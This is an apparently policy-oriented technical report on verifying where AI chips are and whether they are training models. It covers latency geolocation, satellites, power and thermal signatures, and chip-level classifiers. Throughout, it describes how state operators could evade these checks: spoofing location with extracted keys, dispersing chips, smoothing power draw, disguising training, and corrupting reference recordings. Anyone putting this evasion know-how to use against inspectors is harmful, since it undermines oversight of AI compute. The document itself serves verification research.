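A remote location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen can't reply to a Singapore landmark in under 26 milliseconds, whatever software it runs.

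The operator can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove the delay caused by distance. Extra delay makes the chip appear farther away, as do roundabout cables or a slow network. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, while a slow reply may only mean a bad connection. Measuring from several landmarks in different directions narrows the area where the chip could be.

Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* reports that one start-up located an H100 to within 500 kilometres, using Google data centres as landmarks. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

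A location check with a 500-kilometre radius is often enough for export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in, but it is much less useful for a training ban. If a state trucks 10,000 chips from a declared site to a covert one 50 kilometres away, they will still pass. A landmark inside the declared building could do better in principle, since a tenth of a millisecond of delay corresponds to 10 kilometres, but the verifier would need to know the chip's own processing time to about that precision. The host would also have to let the landmark in.

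The check depends even more on the secret key. Someone who extracts the key can install it in another device at the permitted address, and that device will then respond in place of the missing chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A state with good laboratories and thousands of chips to practise on is far harder to defend against than a smuggler.

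Chips that are switched off can't respond to signal-delay checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that these checks therefore offer little visibility during shipping and storage. IAPS suggests using them as a first filter, with video or physical inspections when something looks wrong. CSET similarly prefers a central system of this kind backed by inspections. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

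Cost is probably not the main obstacle to location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. CSET calls the cost feasible but non-trivial, which is compatible with that estimate because someone also has to run the servers and investigate the leads.

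### Law and products in late 2026

The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described optional software that would use signal delay to indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia now offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on the customer's servers streams readings to Nvidia's cloud and cryptographically checks the GPU's integrity. Nvidia described the service as optional when announcing it in December 2025.

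On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers after delivery. The tool assesses location from server readings and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say whether older equipment is included. It also cautions against thinking of the tool as a GPS tracker or a remote off switch.

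Even if all 100,000 GPUs are recent models, they make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute. The requirement also depends on customers installing the program, which smugglers won't do. The useful signal is therefore a chip that Nvidia has sold but whose serial number never appears in the program's reports. That is a reasonable basis for a commercial audit but would be a weak one for a treaty, because China would have to trust a system run by an American company.

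American law was still unsettled in early December. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately they could do it.

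Senators may add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced that move in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee's chair backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Passing the Chip Security Act wouldn't guarantee signal-delay checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March, notes that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead and would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman objects that audits have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise operators can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

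A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in China can rent GPUs in Malaysia without moving them, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals. In November the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access that, among other things, require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### What satellites show

Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, and using infrared images to detect waste heat. A series of pictures also shows the pace of construction, from cleared ground to walls and a roof, then a substation and rows of cooling equipment. A site without a working power supply or cooling can't be running 100,000 chips, so the pictures give the earliest plausible date that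 the site could have started running them.

Analysts can estimate capacity from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat. Suppose an image shows 120 large chillers, and an analyst judges from their size that each can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. Together they could remove 180 megawatts. If a fifth of them are spares, the site runs at about 144 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

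Each step adds error. The same picture implies 72,000 chips if each chiller is 1.2 megawatts and 30% are spares, but 139,000 if each is 1.8 megawatts and 10% are spares. The substation's transformers provide a second check on the maximum load, but a half-empty building may have the same chillers and transformers as a full one.

Converting power into computation adds a further error. Checking a satellite estimate properly would require the site's true inventory, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI's disclosures allow a partial test of the conversion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power. OpenAI disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

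Even with the power known, Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 ranges from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. An analyst who has to infer the power from chillers should expect a wider range. Epoch's medians imply that OpenAI used about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. So an operator who replaces old chips with new ones can raise a site's computing capacity by more than half without changing anything visible from above.

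These errors matter less if inspectors use the images only to decide where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite pictures to evaluate what states have declared and to plan visits. Wasil and colleagues also cite a private group that used commercial images to spot new tunnels and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Those pictures showed maintenance and possible expansion, and pictures of a data centre would probably show about as much.

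### Hidden and dispersed sites

A new 140-megawatt building in open country would be hard to hide for long, so a state that wanted secrecy would more likely avoid building one. Wasil and colleagues list the options: putting the data centre underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, placing it inside a power plant, or dividing the chips among smaller sites.

Dividing the chips among many sites is probably the easiest way to hide them. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips would draw only 1.4 megawatts each. Each could occupy part of an existing factory or office building, so there would be no construction to see and only a few extra cooling units on the roof. Satellite analysts would have to pick these hundred buildings out of many ordinary ones with similar equipment. Splitting a single training run among the sites has drawbacks, but one site is enough for a run that only just exceeds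 the MIRI draft's limit.

Other evidence then matters more. Customs officials can notice a surge of imports that the declared sites don't explain, although this fails if the country makes its own chips or uses old ones. Banks can flag large hardware purchases, but violators can hide them behind shell companies. Insiders may be the best source, since even a small covert site needs technicians, electricians and managers. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, but they acknowledge that a determined state could keep employees from contacting a foreign inspector. None of these methods has a measured detection rate for covert data centres.

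The ledger and the satellites are most useful together. If 100,000 chips are missing, they need about 140 megawatts to run. If analysts find a large undeclared building with suitable cooling, they have a place to inspect. If they find nothing, the chips may be dispersed, in storage, or hidden under some other industrial load, or the ledger may be wrong. A state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project could not safely assume the worst of these explanations.

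### Whether a building's design reveals its use

There is some basis for expecting training sites to look different from inference sites. Large training runs need a fast network across the whole site. Training sites can also be far from cities, since no user is waiting for an answer, while a company serving customers has some reason to build near its users.

Neither a site's internal network nor its distance from users is a strong clue to whether it is used for training or inference. The network is indoors, where satellites can't see it, and a site with fast links everywhere can also serve chatbots well. The network would be a stronger clue at a site deliberately built with slow links between small groups of chips, but only an inspector inside could confirm that design. A remote site can still serve users, because 2,000 kilometres of distance adds only about 20 milliseconds to a signal's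 round trip, which hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to generate.

Knowing who owns a data center also doesn't help much in identifying whose work runs there. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. One campus can therefore run several companies' work, and the mix can change when contracts change.

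How developers divide their compute is the clearest evidence against inferring the use of chips and buildings from their design. According to Epoch, OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after putting a larger share into R&D in 2024. Even within R&D, most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to research and experiments rather than the final training of its models.

Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP a month. An operator with that many chips could switch them from inference to training, or back, by running different software. Satellite images taken before and after the switch would show the same buildings, substations and chillers.

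## What power draw and heat reveal

Switching a site from inference to training does not change its buildings, but it may change how the site uses electricity. Average power draw over several hours, in megawatts, indicates how much hardware is running. The way the load rises and falls over seconds or over a day might indicate what the hardware is doing. Average draw is easier to measure and harder to fake than these fluctuations, but it is poor evidence of training.

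### What the level indicates

At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a load of 140 megawatts means 100,000 chips, though power per chip varies a good deal at real sites. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts a server's average draw during a long training run at 70–80% of the manufacturer's stated maximum.

Operators also choose how much power to let their chips draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each chip can draw 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for 960. Lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces a chip's performance by only 5% and frees power for more chips. Meta estimates that the same 150 megawatts could have run 108,000 older H100s, with about half the total training performance.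 So an observer who knows a site's exact power but not its chip generation can misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two.

Weather adds a smaller error. Meta set aside about a tenth of its power for cooling and other mechanical systems, but in summer those systems' short-term peaks exceeded that amount. A site can therefore draw more power on a hot afternoon without doing more computation.

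The level of power draw also doesn't show that a site is doing AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw 10 megawatts or more around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Far more sites could account for a smaller load. A month-long run at the MIRI draft's limit needs only 1.4 megawatts, and by the figures the paper cites, between 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres are about that size or larger.

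### Why training has a rhythm

In each training step, the chips compute gradients and then exchange them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia engineers, includes power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. A chip draws close to its rated maximum power while computing and can fall close to its idle level during the exchange. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so thousands pause together and their power swings add up. In these readings, most of the variation repeated at rates between once every five seconds and three times a second.

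Training also causes longer drops in power. The software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, and according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), power then falls steeply and rises sharply again tens of seconds later. Failures cause similar drops at irregular times, because one broken chip can halt all the others until the job restarts.

The chips running a chatbot service draw a burst of power while they process a prompt, usually for less than a second, then settle at a lower level while they generate the answer. Thousands of users send prompts at different moments, so the bursts average out, whereas the spikes in training coincide. The service's total power draw follows a daily cycle that depends on how many people are awake and using it.

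*POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of power draw in training and inference. Its Microsoft researchers were looking for ways to fit more servers under an existing power limit. They found that power in a production training cluster could change by 37.5% of provisioned capacity (the power reserved for the cluster) within two seconds. In an inference cluster, the largest change was 9% over two seconds and 11.8% over 40 seconds. Training peaked at 97% of capacity and inference at 79%.

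These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from chips two or three generations behind today's. They also don't describe bulk inference, since the inference cluster served people waiting for answers. In the study, the depth of the swing also depended on the model. On an eight-chip server, power at the end of a training step fell to 75% of the chips' rated maximum for one model, 50% for another and 20% for a third.

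Larger jobs have larger power swings in absolute terms. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, assuming that each chip's draw varies between 100 and 700 watts and that the power supplies lose a tenth of the energy. Both estimates scale up from individual chips, and public measurements of whole sites are still scarce.

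The best evidence that the rhythm can be detected outside the data centre comes from Dominion Energy, a utility that serves many of Virginia's data centres. Its grid sensors take synchronized readings many times a second. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of these readings contained a cycle repeating about every 2.5 seconds. Dominion's engineers first took it for a fault in the grid's stability, but it turned out to be AI training. So a utility can detect training from its own network, at least when nobody is hiding it, but even specialists with excellent data had to do some work to recognise it.

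### Finding the rhythm with a meter

An inspector with a meter on the site's supply cable has an easier task. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site where one training run accounts for 90% of the AI load and smaller jobs make up the rest. The rhythm of a real run's power draw varies because chips overheat and network links clog. In the simulation, a standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm varied substantially. Software that tracked the changing frequency, a method borrowed from sonar, caught at least 96% using five minutes of readings. The alarm threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run.

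The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low halves of a one-second training step cancel out, and detection falls to about a third. Many existing sensors are too slow, so inspectors would probably have to install their own meter even in a building that already has thousands. The power supplies in Meta's racks, for example, average their readings over one second, and Meta logs them only every few seconds.

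These detection rates may not carry over to real sites. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of the simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against a real service. Most of the disguises they simulated failed, including mixing the training run with other work so that it made up only a fifth of the load. The most effective disguise required about twice as much computation to train an equally good model.

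A run near the MIRI limit could use a much smaller share of a site's power than a fifth. In a 140-megawatt site, a 1,000-chip run takes 1% of the power and swings by perhaps 0.7 megawatts. If the rest of the site consisted of 500 rows of inference servers, each varying independently by the 9% in POLCA, their combined power would vary by about 0.4%, or 0.6 megawatts. The training signal would then be about as large as the noise. Because only the signal repeats, hours of readings might still reveal it, but detecting it would be much harder than in the simulation.

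### How ordinary engineering removes the rhythm

Data-centre operators already have a strong reason, unrelated to any treaty, to flatten these swings in power draw. A load that rises and falls at certain frequencies can make a power station's turbine shafts vibrate or cause oscillations along transmission lines. Utilities therefore limit how fast a large customer's load may change and how much it may vary at those frequencies.

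One fix, fairly quick to deploy, is software that gives the chips pointless work during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly that slows training by less than 5% and runs extra matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. Ardestani and colleagues run a similar program continuously at Meta, with less than 3% overhead, and report that it "completely mitigated" the pulses in a cluster spanning several buildings. Engineers switch it on with a single setting. Cloud provider Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same approach on real training jobs.

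Chip makers have also built power smoothing into the hardware. On the GB200, the operator can set a minimum power that the chip maintains even when idle. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90% of rated power increased a training job's energy use by 10.5%. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the addition of energy storage in the rack. Oracle says these features last one to two years, depending on use, and considers that impractical, but Choukse and colleagues call the GB200 feature's expected life reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years.

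Batteries can flatten the load without wasting energy on pointless work by charging during the pauses and discharging while the chips compute. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery with electrical filters and fits between a rack and the rest of the building. When the rack's power dropped by 80% almost instantly, the draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds.

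Smoothing that satisfies a utility may not hide training from an inspector. The GB200's power floor can't go above 90% of rated power, and short peaks reach 110%, so power can still swing by about 20% of the rated level. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by 10 megawatts. A sensitive meter could easily detect a regular cycle of that size. Even Meta's result may mean only that its own sensors, which were too slow to control the smoothing, no longer detected the pulses.

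Batteries are a more serious obstacle, and their location matters. If the operator puts one large battery beside the substation, the rhythm remains in every cable between the battery and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to one of those cables or putting a second meter on the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, inspectors need meters there too. Both Choukse and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues favour putting batteries in the racks because of cost and reliability. As more operators follow that advice, a meter at the edge of the site will become less useful.

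A steady load is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't training. Smoothing equipment is not in itself a sign of cheating, since a law-abiding operator may need it to get a grid connection.

### Work that looks like something else

The power draw of inference doesn't always rise and fall with daily demand. A company that has a model summarise millions of documents can queue the work and keep its chips busy all night. A chatbot operator also has a commercial reason to run such batch jobs in the quiet hours. The site's total power draw then becomes as flat as that of a training site whose draw has been smoothed. If the operator runs training in those hours instead, the daily power record may look the same.

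Kimpson and colleagues warn that some inference can also have a regular rhythm, because bulk jobs, or groups of servers that only read prompts, can repeat the same computation and data transfer in step. The hardware can produce cycles too. In their tests, the power controller of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, caused a fluctuation that repeated every two to three seconds, close to the period in Dominion's data. They expect this effect to fade in a large cluster because the controllers don't act together. Dominion also recorded a faster oscillation, nearly 15 cycles a second, that lasted about two hours and came from backup power equipment in a data centre.

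Conversely, training can draw steady power if engineers overlap computation with communication so that the chips rarely stop. Large sites also run several jobs at once, and a meter at the entrance records only their combined power draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying workloads from measures such as power is likely difficult when a state is trying to deceive inspectors. It says the prospects are better if the host temporarily lets inspectors examine the code, because they could then record what each kind of job looks like on that site's hardware.

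### Outside the fence

A substation is a good place to measure a data center's power draw. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that a surge that starts in the racks appears at full size in the substation and at the grid connection, because the chips stay in step. Power supplies smooth out changes faster than about a twentieth of a second, but a one-second cycle passes through.

Stolen utility records would usually be much less informative. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Even a five-minute interval contains hundreds of training steps, and the records would show only the average power draw across them. That could reveal a daily cycle or a long outage, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish a training run from steady batch inference.

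An agent near the site could estimate its power draw without the utility's data by measuring the magnetic field around the site's power line. A 230-kilovolt line supplying 140 megawatts carries about 350 amperes. Fifty metres away, with typical spacing between the wires, the field is about a third of a microtesla, which a portable instrument can record many times a second. The field weakens with the square of the distance, so at a kilometre it is 400 times weaker than at fifty metres and hard to distinguish from other sources. The agent would have to get close and would need to know that the line serves only that site.

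Very large swings can be detectable much farther away. Choukse and colleagues recount that in January 2019 a malfunctioning power plant in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 megawatts. Jensen and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, report effects hundreds of miles away but attribute it to a fluctuating load, not a power plant. If engineers can disagree about the source of a well-studied disturbance, a foreign intelligence service should be cautious about tracing a faint one to a particular building. It would also need sensors on the same grid as the data centre. The United States and China have separate grids, so neither can monitor the other's data centres this way from home.

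### Heat from orbit

Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites because waste heat is hard to mask. But finding a hot building is much easier than telling what its chips are computing.

The American Landsat satellites record thermal images with pixels 100 metres across. Each satellite passes over a given place every 16 days, and the current pair together pass over it every 8 days. A 29-day training run would therefore appear in three or four images, or fewer if there were clouds. In strong sunlight, the 10,000 square metres covered by one pixel receive about 10 megawatts, as much heat as 7,000 chips give off, which makes the chips' heat harder to distinguish. Night images avoid that problem. Sites that cool by evaporating water are harder to measure at any hour, because much of their heat leaves as vapour without making any surface very hot.

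In 2023 the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with 3.5-metre pixels, small enough to distinguish individual cooling units, but its camera failed within months. Geostationary weather satellites take an image about every ten minutes, but their thermal pixels are around 2 kilometres wide, so a data centre's heat blends with that of its surroundings.

Even a perfect thermal camera filming continuously would miss the rhythm of training steps, because the cooling system averages out the heat. Suppose a 140-megawatt site circulates 1,000 tonnes of cooling water. Warming that water by one degree takes 4.2 billion joules. If each training step adds 70 megawatts for half a second, the extra 35 million joules warm the water by less than a hundredth of a degree before the next pause cancels the change. If the operator permanently switched off half the chips, the water temperature would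 change by about a degree a minute until the cooling adjusted.

Infrared images can help estimate a site's size or reveal that a supposedly empty building is running. A series taken by day and by night might show a daily cycle. The images can't show training steps, and a 30-second checkpoint would barely register.

### Three times the energy per token

Smoothing a site's power draw hides the regular swings that training produces, but training still takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. An inspector might therefore ignore the swings and check whether the site used too much energy for the text it handled.

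That check needs a token count, which a power meter doesn't measure. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) estimates that a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s would use 49 gigawatt-hours in a 90-day training run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run would perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what the same energy could do with a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Use of 49 gigawatt-hours | Energy per token | Tokens processed |
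|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.2 joules | 148 trillion |
| Inference, equally efficient | 0.4 joules | 444 trillion |
| Inference at a fifth of the speed and 60% of the power | 1.2 joules | 148 trillion |

An observer who knows only the energy can't tell these rows apart. The third row could realistically describe chips that generate text one token at a time. In that row the threefold difference disappears, and even a correct token count wouldn't separate inference from training.

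Asking the operator for the token count helps only if inspectors can check it. Suppose the operator declares 444 trillion tokens of efficient inference but served only 296 trillion and used the remaining third of the energy for training. The meter reading would still match the declaration, but the hidden training would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the MIRI draft's limit.

With an accurate count of the tokens a site has processed, inspectors can usefully compare its power draw with the energy inference should need. The comparison is only rough, because energy per token depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how many users the chips serve at once. If inspectors could predict a 140-megawatt site's consumption to within 20%, as much as 28 megawatts could go unexplained. That would power 20,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours.

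Energy use is better for setting an upper limit on training. If a site has only H100s and used 49 gigawatt-hours, it almost certainly didn't complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, because that would have required 60% more computation per unit of energy than assumed here. But Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt, so inspectors would have to know which chips the site has. And at the MIRI draft's limit, the same amount of energy would be enough for about 60 prohibited runs.

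## Reading the workload at the chip

A meter at a data centre's entrance records the combined power draw of thousands of chips. Readings from a single chip avoid that mixing, and they can include memory use, clock speed and other measurements that a power meter doesn't provide. In laboratory tests, such readings identify training very well. But the suspected violator owns the chip, the server and the building, so it is hard to get readings that it hasn't altered.

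### Nine built-in readings

Nvidia's GPUs already take readings of their own activity so that operators can manage them. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these readings are enough to recognise training. Their software collects nine numbers once a second: how busy the processor and the memory each are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the amounts of data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server. Every Nvidia GPU since the 2016 Pascal generation provides these numbers, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. A more detailed method that relies on Nvidia's profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. None of the nine numbers contains model weights, training data or users' text.

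The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. They count 162 workloads, though the categories they list add up to only about 150. Training accounts for 867 of the recordings, including 421 in which the researchers disguised it. Another 352 are of inference. The remaining 185 include physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters, split across as many as eight chips.

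To classify a recording, the software cuts it into 30-second windows. For each window it calculates features such as average power, how much the power varies, whether a pattern repeats, and how closely power and memory activity rise and fall together. A random forest, which here is a collection of 400 decision trees, then sorts the windows. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, built from a different random selection of labelled examples. The trees' combined vote gives a probability that the chip was training.

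The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It detected training in 98.9% of the windows that contained it and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of those that didn't. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari never split one recording's windows between the learning and test data, so the classifier couldn't score well by recognising a recording it had already seen.

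The classifier was also tested on each of nine GPU models after training on the other eight. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, where it was above 99%. After training on only one consumer GPU, the classifier was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Inspectors would therefore need examples from a variety of chips, but not from every model they might encounter. All nine models are Nvidia's, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs or Huawei's AI chips.

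Disguising the training lowered detection, to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases that the classifier had not seen before.

These results are good enough to justify developing the method, but the false-positive rate applies to each window. An hour of ordinary inference on one chip contains 120 windows, so a rate of 3.06% would produce about four false alarms. They probably wouldn't arrive steadily, because some permitted workloads resemble training more than others. One chip might go weeks without a false alarm while another triggers them all day. Inspectors could wait for several suspicious windows in a row, which would remove scattered errors but wouldn't help with a workload that always looks like training. The number of false alarms across many sites also depends on how rare violations are, and more than half the recordings in this dataset were of training.

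Larger jobs may be easier to recognise. In the tests with several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when the disguise was new to it, because exchanging data between chips also affects each chip's readings. The largest job tested used eight chips, though, and a run at the MIRI draft's limit would use about 1,000 chips for a month.

### Measuring the current from outside

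An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's own readings can measure the current going into it with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire that clips around a power cable without cutting it. A changing current in the cable induces a small voltage in the loop, which a separate instrument records without using the operator's software.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped such a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier, also a random forest, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

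This coil can't measure current that is steady or changes more slowly than about 34 times a second, so it misses the one-second rhythm that a site meter is meant to detect. It does pick up the sequence of operations within a training step. The clearest sign is a brief dip in power when the software updates the weights, because the chip is then reading and rewriting a large amount of memory while doing little arithmetic. A computation counts as training only if it changes the weights, so this dip is about as close as an outside instrument can get to observing the prohibited act.

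Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the other only 48–88% of the time. An extra rule that checks for the weight update raised that to at least 98%. They added the rule after discovering the weakness, so 48–88% is probably a better guide to how well the classifier would detect an unanticipated disguise. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

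### Looking for anything undeclared

Both of these classifiers learn what training looks like, and both are less accurate when it looks unfamiliar. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this problem by modeling only permitted work. The operator declares what the chip will run, and inspectors record the supply current while the chip runs it. Software uses the recording to model the normal range of readings, then raises an alarm whenever later readings fall outside that range. This method needs no examples of training or of ways to hide it.

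Kimpson used a Rogowski coil to record 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current while the chip idled, ran inference or ran training. Idling and inference were the declared work. A model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training hidden by five methods. Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor while a chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training. It detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

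The detection result is more certain than the false-alarm result. With no misses in 188 episodes, a true miss rate above about 1.6% is unlikely, at least for these five methods. There was only one false alarm, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. Kimpson didn't test an operator who studies the monitor and adapts to it.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare, which may not be training. If a company starts serving a new model, or an engineer installs faster inference software, the current may change enough to set off the alarm. So an operator that updates its software every week might need a new reference recording every week. That's tolerable if the parties have a routine for declaring changes, but the method would be useless to an observer with no declaration to compare against.

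The method also depends completely on a good reference recording. If the recording left out something the operator is allowed to do, inspectors would notice immediately and make a better one. When Kimpson left out idling, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip spent idle.

The failure is much harder to notice if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what they believe is inference. The monitoring software then treats training as normal work. Kimpson found that such a monitor can miss hidden training later while raising no alarms on declared work, so its output looks the same as that of a working monitor at a compliant site.

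Inspectors can expose this by running a known training job on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. They could also make the reference recording on a chip of their own, using the declared model and software. Whether a recording from one chip would work for another is uncertain. In a separate experiment on older A100 chips, described below, the energy used per operation differed by only 2–3% between chips of the same model. This is encouraging, but that experiment measured total energy, whereas this monitor relies on the detailed shape of the current.

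### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues make a harsher assumption, that the operator may have altered both the chip and the server, so inspectors can't trust readings from either. Inspectors can still give the chip a problem that only a fast GPU could solve in time and measure how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should come late.

Monfared and colleagues built four such tests. One has the chip search for a number that satisfies a mathematical condition, which keeps many of its processing units busy at once. Another requires a long chain of calculations, each depending on the last, so extra processing units don't help. A third consists of large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as most AI work. Inspectors can check each answer with far less computation than it took to produce. The answers took longer when a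 language model was running on the chip at the same time, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. Inspectors fill a large part of it with random data, 60 gigabytes in the H100 experiment. At unpredictable times, they send a fresh random number and ask for a result that the chip can compute only by reading scattered pieces of that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch the pieces over a slower connection. In the experiment this added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to notice even over a network. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit on the chip alongside the test data, so it could be detected from the delay.

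None of the four tests identifies training. The competing workloads in the experiments were all language models doing inference, so the results show that inspectors can tell a busy or full chip from an idle one. That would help at a site whose owner claims to have switched off its chips, but chips at a site allowed to serve chatbot users should be busy anyway. Monfared and colleagues don't give false-positive or false-negative rates, and leave the choice of alarm thresholds to future work.

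The memory test might be more useful for restricting training than for detecting it. An 80-gigabyte chip that has to keep 60 gigabytes of test data has 20 left. The usual training method takes 10 bytes per parameter, as noted earlier, so the chip could train a model of at most 2 billion parameters, whereas inference at 2 bytes per parameter could use a model of nearly 10 billion. An operator could still train a larger model by splitting it across many chips, but would need about four times as many as without the test. Legitimate users would also lose 60 gigabytes on each chip.

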